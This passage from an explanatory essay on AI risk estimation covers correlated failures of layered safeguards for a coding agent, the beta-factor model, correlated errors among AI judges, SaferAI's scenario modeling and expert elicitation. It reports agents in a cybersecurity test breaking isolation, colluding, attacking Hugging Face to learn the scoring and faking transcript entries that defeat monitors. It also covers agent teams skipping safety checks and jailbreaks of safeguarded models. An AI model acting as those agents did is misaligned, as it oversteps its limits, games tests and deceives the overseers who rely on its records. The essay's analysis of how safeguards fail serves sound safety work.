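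With those details, a developer can use a statement such as "no success in 3,000 expert hours" to compare two versions of a safeguard, provided equally skilled teams attack both. The developer can also judge whether breaking the safeguard would cost a typical criminal more than they would gain, as long as the criminal can't get the method from somebody else. And if breaking in takes days of suspicious activity, the developer may have time to notice and close the account.

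We can't convert the statement into a yearly frequency without knowing how many attackers there will be and how much effort they will make. It also describes only the attacks available at the time. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so later attackers may need fewer hours than human experts needed in 2025.

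Test results also don't cover events that the testers weren't counting. Anthropic had stated that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and this was still true when a report of a narrower jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls within days of the model's release, and Anthropic suspended access to it.

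## Multiplying the failure chances of several safeguards

The coding agent takes 1,000 destructive actions a year, and its permission check, monitor and backup have failure probabilities of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01. The estimate of one serious loss per century assumes that these safeguards fail independently. Without that assumption, the clean tests of each safeguard are consistent with nearly five losses a year. The true figure probably lies between the two, depending on how often the safeguards fail together.

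### What the plain product leaves out

The exact chance that all three layers fail on the same destructive action is

P(check fails) × P(monitor fails, given that the check failed) × P(backup fails, given that both failed)

The plain product uses each layer's overall failure probability instead. This gives the right answer if one layer's failure doesn't change the probability that the next one fails. A corroded valve and an operator's absence from the control room may be close to independent in this way.

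Safeguards against a coding agent may not fail independently. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 destructive actions in a year look like routine cleanup, and that both the permission check and the monitor always miss these. Of the other 990, the check misses 90 and the monitor misses none. Overall, the check misses 10% of the actions and the monitor misses 1%, as the developer assumed. Multiplying these rates predicts that one action will get past both safeguards, but ten will, because the monitor misses 10% of the 100 actions that get past the check.

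The two layers in this example share no code, data or staff, but they fail together because the same actions are hard for both. Multiplying their failure chances therefore gives too low a figure for the chance that both fail. The figure can instead be too high if the developer trains the monitor on actions that the check has missed, because the monitor may then do better on those actions than on others.

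A developer who tests the monitor on a random sample of destructive actions will measure the 1% failure rate. The calculation needs the 10% rate, which the developer can get from records of real use because they contain only the actions that the check let through. This works only if somebody notices the monitor's failures.

### Common causes and the beta factor

The International Atomic Energy Agency defines common-cause failures as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. These failures also require a coupling mechanism, which is the term *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) uses for whatever exposes the components to the same cause. For two AI safeguards, the root cause might be a type of command missing from the training data, and the coupling mechanism might be that both use models trained on that data.

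Analysts can put the shared parts they know about directly into the model. Jahanian does this in a case study of a road tunnel with ten subsystems, some of which may serve several safety functions. The study lists all 1,024 combinations of working and failed subsystems and adds up those that lead to each outcome. This method still assumes that the subsystems fail independently.

For the causes that nobody has listed, the simplest tool is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of each layer's failures comes from a common cause that defeats every layer at once, and that the rest are independent. For two layers that each fail with probability p,

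chance that both fail = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

Suppose the coding agent's developer lets an AI model run the backup, and this model belongs to the same family as the monitor. Each layer still fails 1 time in 100, but 10% of the failures have a common cause. Then the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.009² = 0.00108, or about 1 in 930. If the permission check remains independent, the agent causes 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.00108 = 0.11 serious losses a year, or about one every nine years. The estimate for other values of β is:

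| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that monitor and backup both fail | Serious losses per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 1 in 930 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 1 |

Even a 1% share doubles the estimate. At 10%, nearly all joint failures come from the common cause, which changes what is worth improving. Making both layers ten times as reliable would cut losses by a factor of about 11, rather than the 100 expected from simply multiplying the failure probabilities. Adding a third AI layer from the same family, also with a failure probability of 0.01, would cut losses by only 7%, because the common cause would make that layer fail too.

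Engineers can estimate β for physical equipment from maintenance records. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) gives values for the petroleum industry based on operating experience. A review of about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six petroleum facilities found higher values than those in many data sources. AI safeguards don't yet have a comparable record, so the 10% used here is an assumption.

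### Programs written separately that failed together

The best-known test of independence concerned ordinary software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment.

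Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected if the programs failed independently. In two of those cases, eight programs failed.

One pair of programs shows how badly multiplying failure rates can underestimate joint failures. A program from the University of Virginia failed 323 of the million cases, and one from the University of California, Irvine, failed 936. If their failures were independent, they would be expected to fail together on about 0.3 cases. But the Irvine program failed all 323 cases that the Virginia program failed. Although the Irvine program succeeded on more than 99.9% of cases, as a backup it would have caught none of the Virginia program's failures.

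About half of the faults involved two or more programs. More than one student, for example, checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of 180 degrees, but forgot that the angle can also be zero. Knight and Leveson attributed this mistake to a poor understanding of geometry, not to the specification. They limited their conclusion to this one application and did not conclude that using several versions is pointless. Some supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

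Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 predicted. Many of the agents made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Even among the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same cases.

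Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues took the majority output of every possible trio of programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. But more than half of the single-program average came from one program that failed 10,469 times, and two better programs can outvote it. Voting helped much less with the shared mistake. The 95th-percentile program failed 429 cases, and the 95th-percentile trio failed 419.

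Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among three or five programs achieved about 43% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. The figure was below 30% when one model wrote all the programs.

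### Models that make the same mistakes

Many AI safeguards are language models that judge another model's work, so it matters most whether different models misjudge the same cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. If this continues, better models will make better individual safeguards, but multiplying their failure chances will give a less accurate estimate of how often they all fail together.

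In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, by the effective-sample-size formula that analysts use for similar test prompts. Some items were ambiguous to people, and the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators, so this test may exaggerate how often monitors would make the same clear mistake.

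Several of these studies measure majority votes, but protection layers work differently, because any one of them can stop an action. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a system that needed only one correct objection would have failed on 1.6%. That failure rate is far lower than the vote's, but far higher than it would be if the models' errors were independent. Fifteen models that were each wrong half the time, independently, would all be wrong on only about 1 question in 33,000.

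In the largest such comparison, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The true share may be lower, because an error in the answer key or the automatic grading would make every model look wrong.

These studies show that independence is a poor default assumption, but none of their percentages can serve as β for the coding agent. The models often got 10% to 35% of questions wrong, and nobody knows whether errors in spotting a destructive command are equally correlated.

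### When the agents influence one another

The calculation also assumes that the agent's failures are independent of one another. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

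Most of the 700 agents that joined the attack did so after reading messages from other agents, and far fewer would probably have joined if they had been unable to communicate. For a frequency estimate, the incident is therefore closer to one event than to 700, and one event is consistent with an average of anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 such events per test of this kind. The estimate would be much more precise if each agent had decided independently. Suppose there were 20,000 agents, so that 3.5% of them joined. With independent decisions, a repeat of the test would produce between 650 and 750 attackers about 95% of the time.

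METR found that cooperation also let the agents reach milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own task to run experiments that would inform the others. One agent coordinated much of the work. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments that originated with it.

OpenAI's report attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages from other agents. Multiplying the chances of these three things would give too low a probability for the incident, because they were connected. According to METR, the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, and the search led them to one another.

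The incident also weakened a safeguard. Agents had faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, although always on a small scale. A monitor that relies on transcripts would then fail because of the same misbehavior it was meant to catch, which breaks the rule that an initiating event must not disable a protection layer.

### More agents, less checking

Agents can also fail together without planning to misbehave. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked AI agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided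 it among eight coding agents that used the same model.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. On a second task, which involved a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview's gap was 3 points, the smallest of the five models. A developer therefore can't predict a team's safety from tests of one agent, or from the same team's results on a different task.

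On the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it was missing sick patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had discovered it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. The explanation was weaker for the news recommender, where the same behaviors consistently accounted for part of the gap for only one model.

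Adding a safeguard can make the existing ones worse, which is a separate problem from correlated errors. Suppose one reviewer always checks and misses 10% of failures. The developer adds an equally good reviewer and expects the pair to miss 1%. But each now relies on the other and checks only half the time, so each misses 55%. Even if they fail independently, together they miss 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%, which is three times as many as the first reviewer missed alone.

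In the experiments, requiring reviewers' approval for each piece of work didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers' instructions emphasized safety. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's code, and have the manager write a safety specification for the team. All the models were Anthropic's, so other companies' models may respond differently.

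### Diverse models and safeguards without AI

An obvious reply is to build the monitor and the backup on models from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for what this can achieve. If two layers fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their failures have correlation ρ, then

chance that both fail = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

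Researchers tested 15 models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose slightly even though the correlation fell.

Diversity should matter more for layers that rarely fail. When two layers each fail 1 time in 100, almost all joint failures come from the correlation term. If the correlations from that experiment applied to the coding agent, changing families would lower its losses from 0.37 to 0.27 a year, a worthwhile reduction but still far above the 0.01 that independence would give.

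A safeguard that doesn't use AI may help more than one that does, even if it is less reliable. Suppose the developer replaces the AI-run backup with ordinary copying software that fails 1 time in 20, independently of the monitor. Losses fall from 0.11 to 0.05 a year, although the new backup fails five times as often as the old one. The independent backup would remain the better choice until its failure rate reached almost 11%.

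Safeguards that don't use AI can fail for the same reason too, such as one administrator's mistake or a stolen password. People can also repeat each other's misjudgments. According to OpenAI's report, an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On June 27, responders linked suspicious activity to a similar board but advised that there was no need to stop the test. Leaders responsible for incident response did not learn what the messages meant until after the July attack. An analyst who counted the two discoveries as independent chances to prevent the attack would have overestimated the company's protection.

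### Testing the layers together

The most direct way to avoid assuming that the layers fail independently is to send destructive actions through all of them at once and count how many get past every one. By the rule of three, it would take 300,000 varied and independent tests without a failure to support the original estimate that 1 destructive action in 100,000 defeats all three layers. Supporting a rate of 0.11 losses a year would take about 28,000. Both numbers are far above the 627 tests that seemed sufficient for the layers separately, but a developer could run the tests automatically on copies of databases.

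Testing the layers in pairs isn't enough to show how often they all fail together. Suppose three layers each fail 1 time in 100, and each pair fails together 1 time in 1,000. If the third layer fails whenever the other two do, all three fail together 1 time in 1,000. If the third always works when the other two fail, all three never fail together. Pairwise tests would give the same results in both cases. Chen proved this in general and found that it matters in practice. A statistical model fitted to every pair of the 67 models predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.3% of the mathematics problems, less than half the observed share. Chen recommends measuring the joint failure rate directly and putting a Clopper–Pearson interval around it.

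Like other tests, joint tests cover only the kinds of action the developer thought to include, and an attacker may find others.

### Bounding the dependence

A developer who can't run enough joint tests can still calculate an upper limit, because the layers can't all fail together more often than the most reliable one fails. If the three failure probabilities are correct, at most 1 destructive action in 100 can cause a serious loss, or ten losses a year. Multiplying the three probabilities as if the layers failed independently gives 0.01 a year, so the assumption about dependence alone can change the estimate a thousandfold.

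Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to show, without knowing the right answers, that two models share errors. They presented each claim together with its opposite, such as "x is greater than y" and "x is less than y". If both models accept both claims, they must share at least one mistake. In one comparison, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, and this check could prove that at least 11% were. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so finding no shared errors doesn't establish that the models' errors are independent.

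To lower the top of the range, the developer has to justify a maximum value for β with joint tests and a list of what the layers share. If the evidence supports a maximum of 10% for the monitor and backup, and the permission check is independent of both, the developer can claim 0.11 losses a year. If the evidence supports a maximum of only 50%, the developer should claim 0.5.

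## Estimates built from scenarios and expert judgment

Some harms have never happened, so no log or test can supply their rate. For these, analysts write out a scenario, find data for the steps that resemble past events, and ask experts to estimate the rest. In December 2025 SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published a method for doing this. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

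1. Choose a scenario: who attacks, whom they attack, and how.
2. Break it down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that each step of an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success.
3. Estimate these values for attackers who get no real help from AI. This is the baseline.
4. Choose an indicator of AI ability, such as the score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).
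5. Ask experts how each value would change if the attackers had an AI system with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation into a range for the yearly damage.

The method assumes that attackers already have unrestricted use of the AI system. To estimate how often a particular model would contribute to harm, an analyst would also need the probability that attackers get past its safeguards.

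### A ransomware scenario, from inputs to output

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In one, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a small company through unpatched software, steals its data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom.

Nobody has counted these groups. SaferAI assumed that 700 "affiliates" rent ransomware from its developers, and that about 200 of them are groups of this size. It then assumed that 40% of those attack companies this small, that 40% of the remainder both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of what is left break in through unpatched software. That leaves about nine groups, which SaferAI rounded to ten. Less and more generous percentages gave the low and high values:

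| Baseline input | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |

A ransomware attempt has five uncertain technical steps. The group has a 60% chance of getting in, 50% of running its software, 70% of gaining administrator rights, 65% of spreading through the network and 80% of encrypting the files. Each figure is the chance of success once the previous step has succeeded, so multiplying them gives about an 11% chance that all five succeed. The other steps nearly always succeed, and SaferAI puts the overall chance at about 10%. About 30% of victims then pay, and the group hopes for an average ransom of about $100,000.

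Multiplying the most likely values gives 10 × 200 × 0.1 = 200 successful attacks a year and 60 ransoms totaling $6 million, not counting the victims' recovery costs.

To get a range, SaferAI uses Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each input, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Each probability comes from a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. Quantities such as the number of groups come from a PERT distribution, which is a Beta curve stretched between a lowest value a and a highest value b. If the most likely value is m, its average is

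(a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

Curves running from 0 to 70 groups and from 0 to 750 attempts per group roughly fit the table. Their averages are 18 groups and 258 attempts, well above the most likely values, because both curves have long upper tails. The average total is therefore about 4,700 attempts a year, more than twice the 2,000 from the simple multiplication. About 90% of the simulated totals would fall between roughly 400 and 13,000 attempts. A 10% success rate would turn these into 40 to 1,300 successful attacks a year, and $1 million to $40 million in ransoms. Uncertainty about the success rate and the size of the ransom would widen the range further.

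The range describes lack of knowledge about the average year and leaves out chance variation between years.

The number of attempts per group looks like an especially weak input, and any error in it would change the total by the same proportion. SaferAI chose 200 after calculating 150 from the hours a group could work, 350 from past attacks, and 400 from the number of ransoms that would keep a group motivated. To get 350, SaferAI assumed that each person carries out about 3.5 successful attacks a year, based partly on LockBit, a ransomware operation with about 190 affiliates and 2,500 victims in four years, or about three victims per affiliate per year. But elsewhere in the model, an affiliate is a group of ten. If LockBit's affiliates were also groups, the figure from past attacks would be 35 attempts per group instead of 350. Some of the other evidence does concern individuals, including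 two convicted LockBit members who each carried out at least 12 attacks in two or three years, so the right figure could be anywhere between 35 and 350.

### Adding AI to the scenario

SaferAI used two benchmarks as indicators. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities to find, exploit or repair. SaferAI ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each. Experts then answered questions of the form "If this is the hardest task an AI system can do, how likely is a group with that system to succeed at this step?"

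Structured expert judgment is a formal procedure for collecting and combining such answers. SaferAI used the IDEA protocol, in which experts estimate alone, discuss their reasons, and then estimate again. For each question they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert had to provide 50 such sets of numbers, one for each of ten inputs at each of five levels of AI ability.

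According to SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, producing the estimates for one scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI asked a language model to play five different security experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected yearly damage was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI, and higher still with a hypothetical system that could do every task in both benchmarks. In the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, the 2025 systems appeared to reduce the damage.

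Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's prediction that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, and partly to the shape of its estimates. The PERT formula shows how the shape affects the result. Suppose the language model raises the most likely number of groups from 10 to 12 to account for AI, but gives a narrow, symmetrical range of 4 to 20. The average is then 12, compared with 18 for the baseline curve from 0 to 70. The simulation would therefore produce fewer attackers on average, even though the most likely number rose.

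The averages can also be too low because experts may not account for rare disasters. Suppose 999 attacks in 1,000 cost $100,000 each and one costs $1 billion. The average is $1.1 million, eleven times the usual cost, but an expert who pictures an ordinary attack will probably estimate about $100,000. SaferAI acknowledges this problem and recommends modeling such extremes separately. It also advises against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

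### Risk bands and Bayesian networks

Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, provide a workbook for making less precise estimates. It leads an assessor through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. The assessor traces how each could lead to harm, then assigns the harm a likelihood band and a severity band. As Murray and colleagues describe it, the bands span orders of magnitude, and a matrix combines them into one of ten risk levels. The likelihood is the product of three factors: the probability that the capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that the misuse leads to harm.

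Bands suit the quality of the evidence better than a figure such as 4,700 attempts a year, and the workbook covers many more hazards than nine detailed scenarios can. But bands can hide large changes in risk. If a band runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, a safeguard that cuts the probability from 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 9,000 leaves the harm in the same band, while a much smaller change near the edge would move it to another. Multiplying bands also gives a very uncertain result. If each of the three factors is known only to within a factor of ten, their product could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range.

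*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows showing which variables influence others. Each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes' values. SaferAI's models are simple Bayesian networks too, but they follow one attack from start to finish. Jackson and colleagues want to represent the wider system, including defenses, and to revise the result as evidence arrives. Their case study is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money.

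The revision follows from the probability tables. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that criminals have widely adopted AI for phishing. Reports of phishing have an 80% chance of doubling within a year if they have, and a 20% chance if they haven't. If reports do double, the probability of wide adoption rises to (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 63%.

These tables quickly become too large to fill in. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs 8 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a standard network can't directly show defenders reacting to attackers who then change their methods.

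| Approach | What it produces | What it represents poorly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SaferAI's scenarios | A range of yearly damage in dollars for each scenario | Defenses that change, and rare attacks that are far worse than average |
| The workbook by Wisakanto and colleagues | A risk level for each hazard, with the assumptions written down | Differences within a band |
| Networks of the kind Jackson and colleagues propose | The probability of crossing a chosen limit, revised as evidence arrives | Feedback between attackers and defenders |

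All three leave out any scenario that nobody listed.

### How far to trust the experts

Experts are well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes, but SaferAI's experts were estimating things that nobody has measured.

Murray and colleagues therefore tested something weaker. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should usually be less sure and give a wider range. The correlation between each expert's distance from the group average and the width of that expert's range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts adjusted for disagreement and others hardly did. This doesn't show who was right, since the whole group could be wrong. Some experts also seemed inattentive. One gave a value with AI that was a third of the value without it, apparently having ignored the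 baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

The experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers, and this disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI system became more capable. This is reasonable, but it makes the estimates least certain for the future systems that matter most.

In a more encouraging test, SaferAI sent an expert reviewer twelve probabilities, after falsifying three of them and their supporting reasons. The reviewer objected to all three, which is some evidence that reviewers catch gross errors, although the test involved only one person.

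*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a larger exercise by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median expert estimated a 0.3% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell back to 0.4% if AI models also had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory.

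Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but tests indicated that a model had done so by April 2025. By their own conditional estimates, the experts should therefore have put the current risk at about 1.5%, five times their baseline of 0.3%. Their forecast of AI progress was wrong even though such progress can be measured, and nobody can yet check either risk estimate.

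Even ten years without such an epidemic would barely help distinguish the two rates. The chance of such a decade is 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would afterwards give the lower rate only a 53% probability.

### Language models as stand-in experts

If language models could replace the experts, analysts could produce thousands of estimates cheaply. SaferAI compared the two on the small-company ransomware scenario. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Errors of that size compound, so if the estimates for the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage were each 70% too low, the total would be 37 times too low. In the comparison, the human experts predicted much larger increases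 in total risk than the language model did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

The language model also sometimes predicted less danger from a more capable AI system than from a less capable one. That shouldn't happen, because its instructions specified that the more capable system could do all the easier tasks as well.

SaferAI found that the language model gave similar answers whichever of the two benchmarks it received, with differences of at most 3.6 percentage points. This consistency doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. The five simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, but this may only be because one model produced all five sets of answers. Given the earlier evidence on correlated errors, five such answers may be little more informative than one.

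Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, raise the further concern that using AI systems to estimate AI risk is circular, and that the systems' answers might become biased or strategic as their abilities grow. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, and its authors include people who worked on each of the three approaches in the table. They don't reject the practice, since human experts are scarce, but they want validation and human oversight. Eight of SaferAI's nine scenarios currently depend on this method, and its estimates differed greatly from human judgment in the only scenario where SaferAI compared them.

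### Why SaferAI treats its inputs as independent

SaferAI's simulation mostly treats the uncertainties about its inputs as independent. Jackson and colleagues write that this assumption is "rarely justified". An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so if experts have underestimated one ability, they have probably underestimated the other.

Suppose an attack has five steps, and AI will raise the chance of success at each to either 50% or 70%, with equal probability. If the five chances are independent, the average chance that the whole attack succeeds is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. If they are all 50% or all 70%, it is (0.5⁵ + 0.7⁵) ÷ 2, or 10%. The average rises by only about a quarter, but the probability of the worst case, in which the attack has a 17% chance of success, rises from 1 in 32 to 1 in 2. Wrongly assuming independence therefore makes the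 upper end of the range look much less likely than it is.

A higher value for one input can also imply a lower value for another. SaferAI derived two of its three figures for attempts per group by dividing past or expected successes by a 10% success rate. If the true success rate is 20%, those two figures should be half as large, and the number of successful attacks would stay the same. A simulation that draws the two inputs separately will sometimes combine a high success rate with a large number of attempts, a combination the original data don't support.

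SaferAI reduces the problem in two ways. It asks for the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded, and in each run of the simulation it takes every value from the same expert, so a pessimist's estimates stay together. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* explains why SaferAI did not also use a copula, a mathematical tool for linking uncertain quantities. The experts would have had to estimate the additional numbers a copula needs, and poor estimates of these could do more harm than good. The number of pairs of inputs also grows quickly, from 10 with five inputs to 45 with ten.

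That is a fair reason not to estimate every link, but it doesn't justify reporting only the independent result. An analyst can rerun the simulation with all the AI-related inputs moving together and publish both ranges, without asking the experts any new questions.

### Asking for the total directly

A commenter on SaferAI's post doubted that the breakdown helps at all. The commenter would instead show experts the AI system and ask them to estimate the yearly damage, so that they could account for things the risk model leaves out, such as criminals attacking more when attacks become profitable, or companies spending more on defense. The commenter also argued that if experts agree on the narrow questions but not on the total, they must disagree about the risk model, and using only their narrow answers hides that disagreement.

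SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and may each imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. It cited studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking a question down improved the estimates, but noted that the studies are old and may not apply to its models. It would like to compare both approaches, but has so far lacked the time and money.

A 2025 survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, comes closer to the commenter's approach. For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, cybersecurity experts and forecasters estimated the chance that a worm, a program that spreads by itself between computers, would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. If AI made the ability to write elite exploits widely available, their median estimate roughly tripled, and the expected yearly damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to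 tens of billions of dollars.

A forecast with a date can be checked, but a single year's outcome is weak evidence. If the yearly chance of such an attack is either 5% or 15%, a year without one has a probability of 95% or 85%, which barely distinguishes the two.

Neither approach is clearly more accurate, but SaferAI's breakdown lets a reader who doubts the 200 attempts per group change that number and recalculate the estimate. Readers can't do this with a direct estimate unless the experts explain how they reached it.

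### Rankings that may survive wrong totals

The usual way to validate a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened, as insurers do with floods. There are no outcomes to compare for catastrophes caused by AI, and we can't wait for them because the models are meant to help prevent them. SaferAI says it hasn't yet checked its cyber models against real incidents either, though this should be possible for common crimes such as ransomware.

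Jackson and colleagues suggest testing the parts instead. In an uplift study, for example, researchers give an AI system to some novices but not others and compare how many in each group complete a task. They can then compare the result with the experts' estimate for that step. Analysts can also vary each input to see which ones change the conclusions, though this can't show that the risk model is right.

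They also argue that models may rank measures the same way even when their estimates of total damage differ, and that the ranking may matter more for decisions. Suppose that, in the ransomware scenario, faster software updates would halve the attackers' chance of success, while better backups would cut ransom payments by 30%. Faster updates would prevent more ransom payments whether the yearly total is $1 million or $40 million, because the uncertain inputs scale the savings from both options equally. The ranking would fail only if the estimated effects were wrong or the attackers adapted.

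Comparisons between scenarios lack this protection. If phishing causes an estimated $10 million of damage and the ransomware estimate runs from $1 million to $40 million, nobody can tell which deserves more money. Agreement among models also means less if they share inputs or experts. If the same language model estimated eight scenarios, a single mistake could lead all eight to support the same ranking.

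### Beliefs about events that happen once

OpenAI's figure of roughly 1,000 alerts in five months is a count. The estimate of 200 successful ransomware attacks a year is based partly on counts and partly on expert judgment where counts are missing, so it is a belief about a frequency. Investigators could still check it, in principle, by counting the attacks that happen each year.

Personal estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are further from anything observable. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century, which includes extinction and other permanent losses of humanity's potential, at about 1 in 10. A 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute compared AI experts with superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. The median AI expert gave a 3%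 chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. These medians differed by a factor of about eight even though the two groups had months to debate.

These numbers are degrees of belief in Kaplan and Garrick's sense. An estimate of 10% isn't an observed frequency of one extinction in ten comparable cases, and dividing it by 100 years doesn't give a measured rate of 0.1% a year. Extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to record it, so no later count can show which forecaster was well calibrated. A forecaster's record on questions whose answers can be checked is only indirect evidence.

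## Failure modes left out of the calculation

The calculations described so far include only the accident sequences that somebody has listed. Completeness is how fully the list covers the ways the harm could happen. If the listed probabilities are right but the list is incomplete, the total is too low, and measuring the listed sequences more precisely won't correct it.

The coding agent's estimate of 0.01 serious losses a year covers only unauthorized destructive actions. Suppose the agent also sometimes writes wrong values into a database during an update that the user authorized. Nothing looks destructive, so the permission check and the monitor don't react, and within weeks the backup system has replaced every good copy with a bad one. If this ruins one database every ten years, the true frequency is 0.11 serious losses a year, eleven times the estimate. More tests of the three safeguards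 against deletion would not reveal this failure mode.

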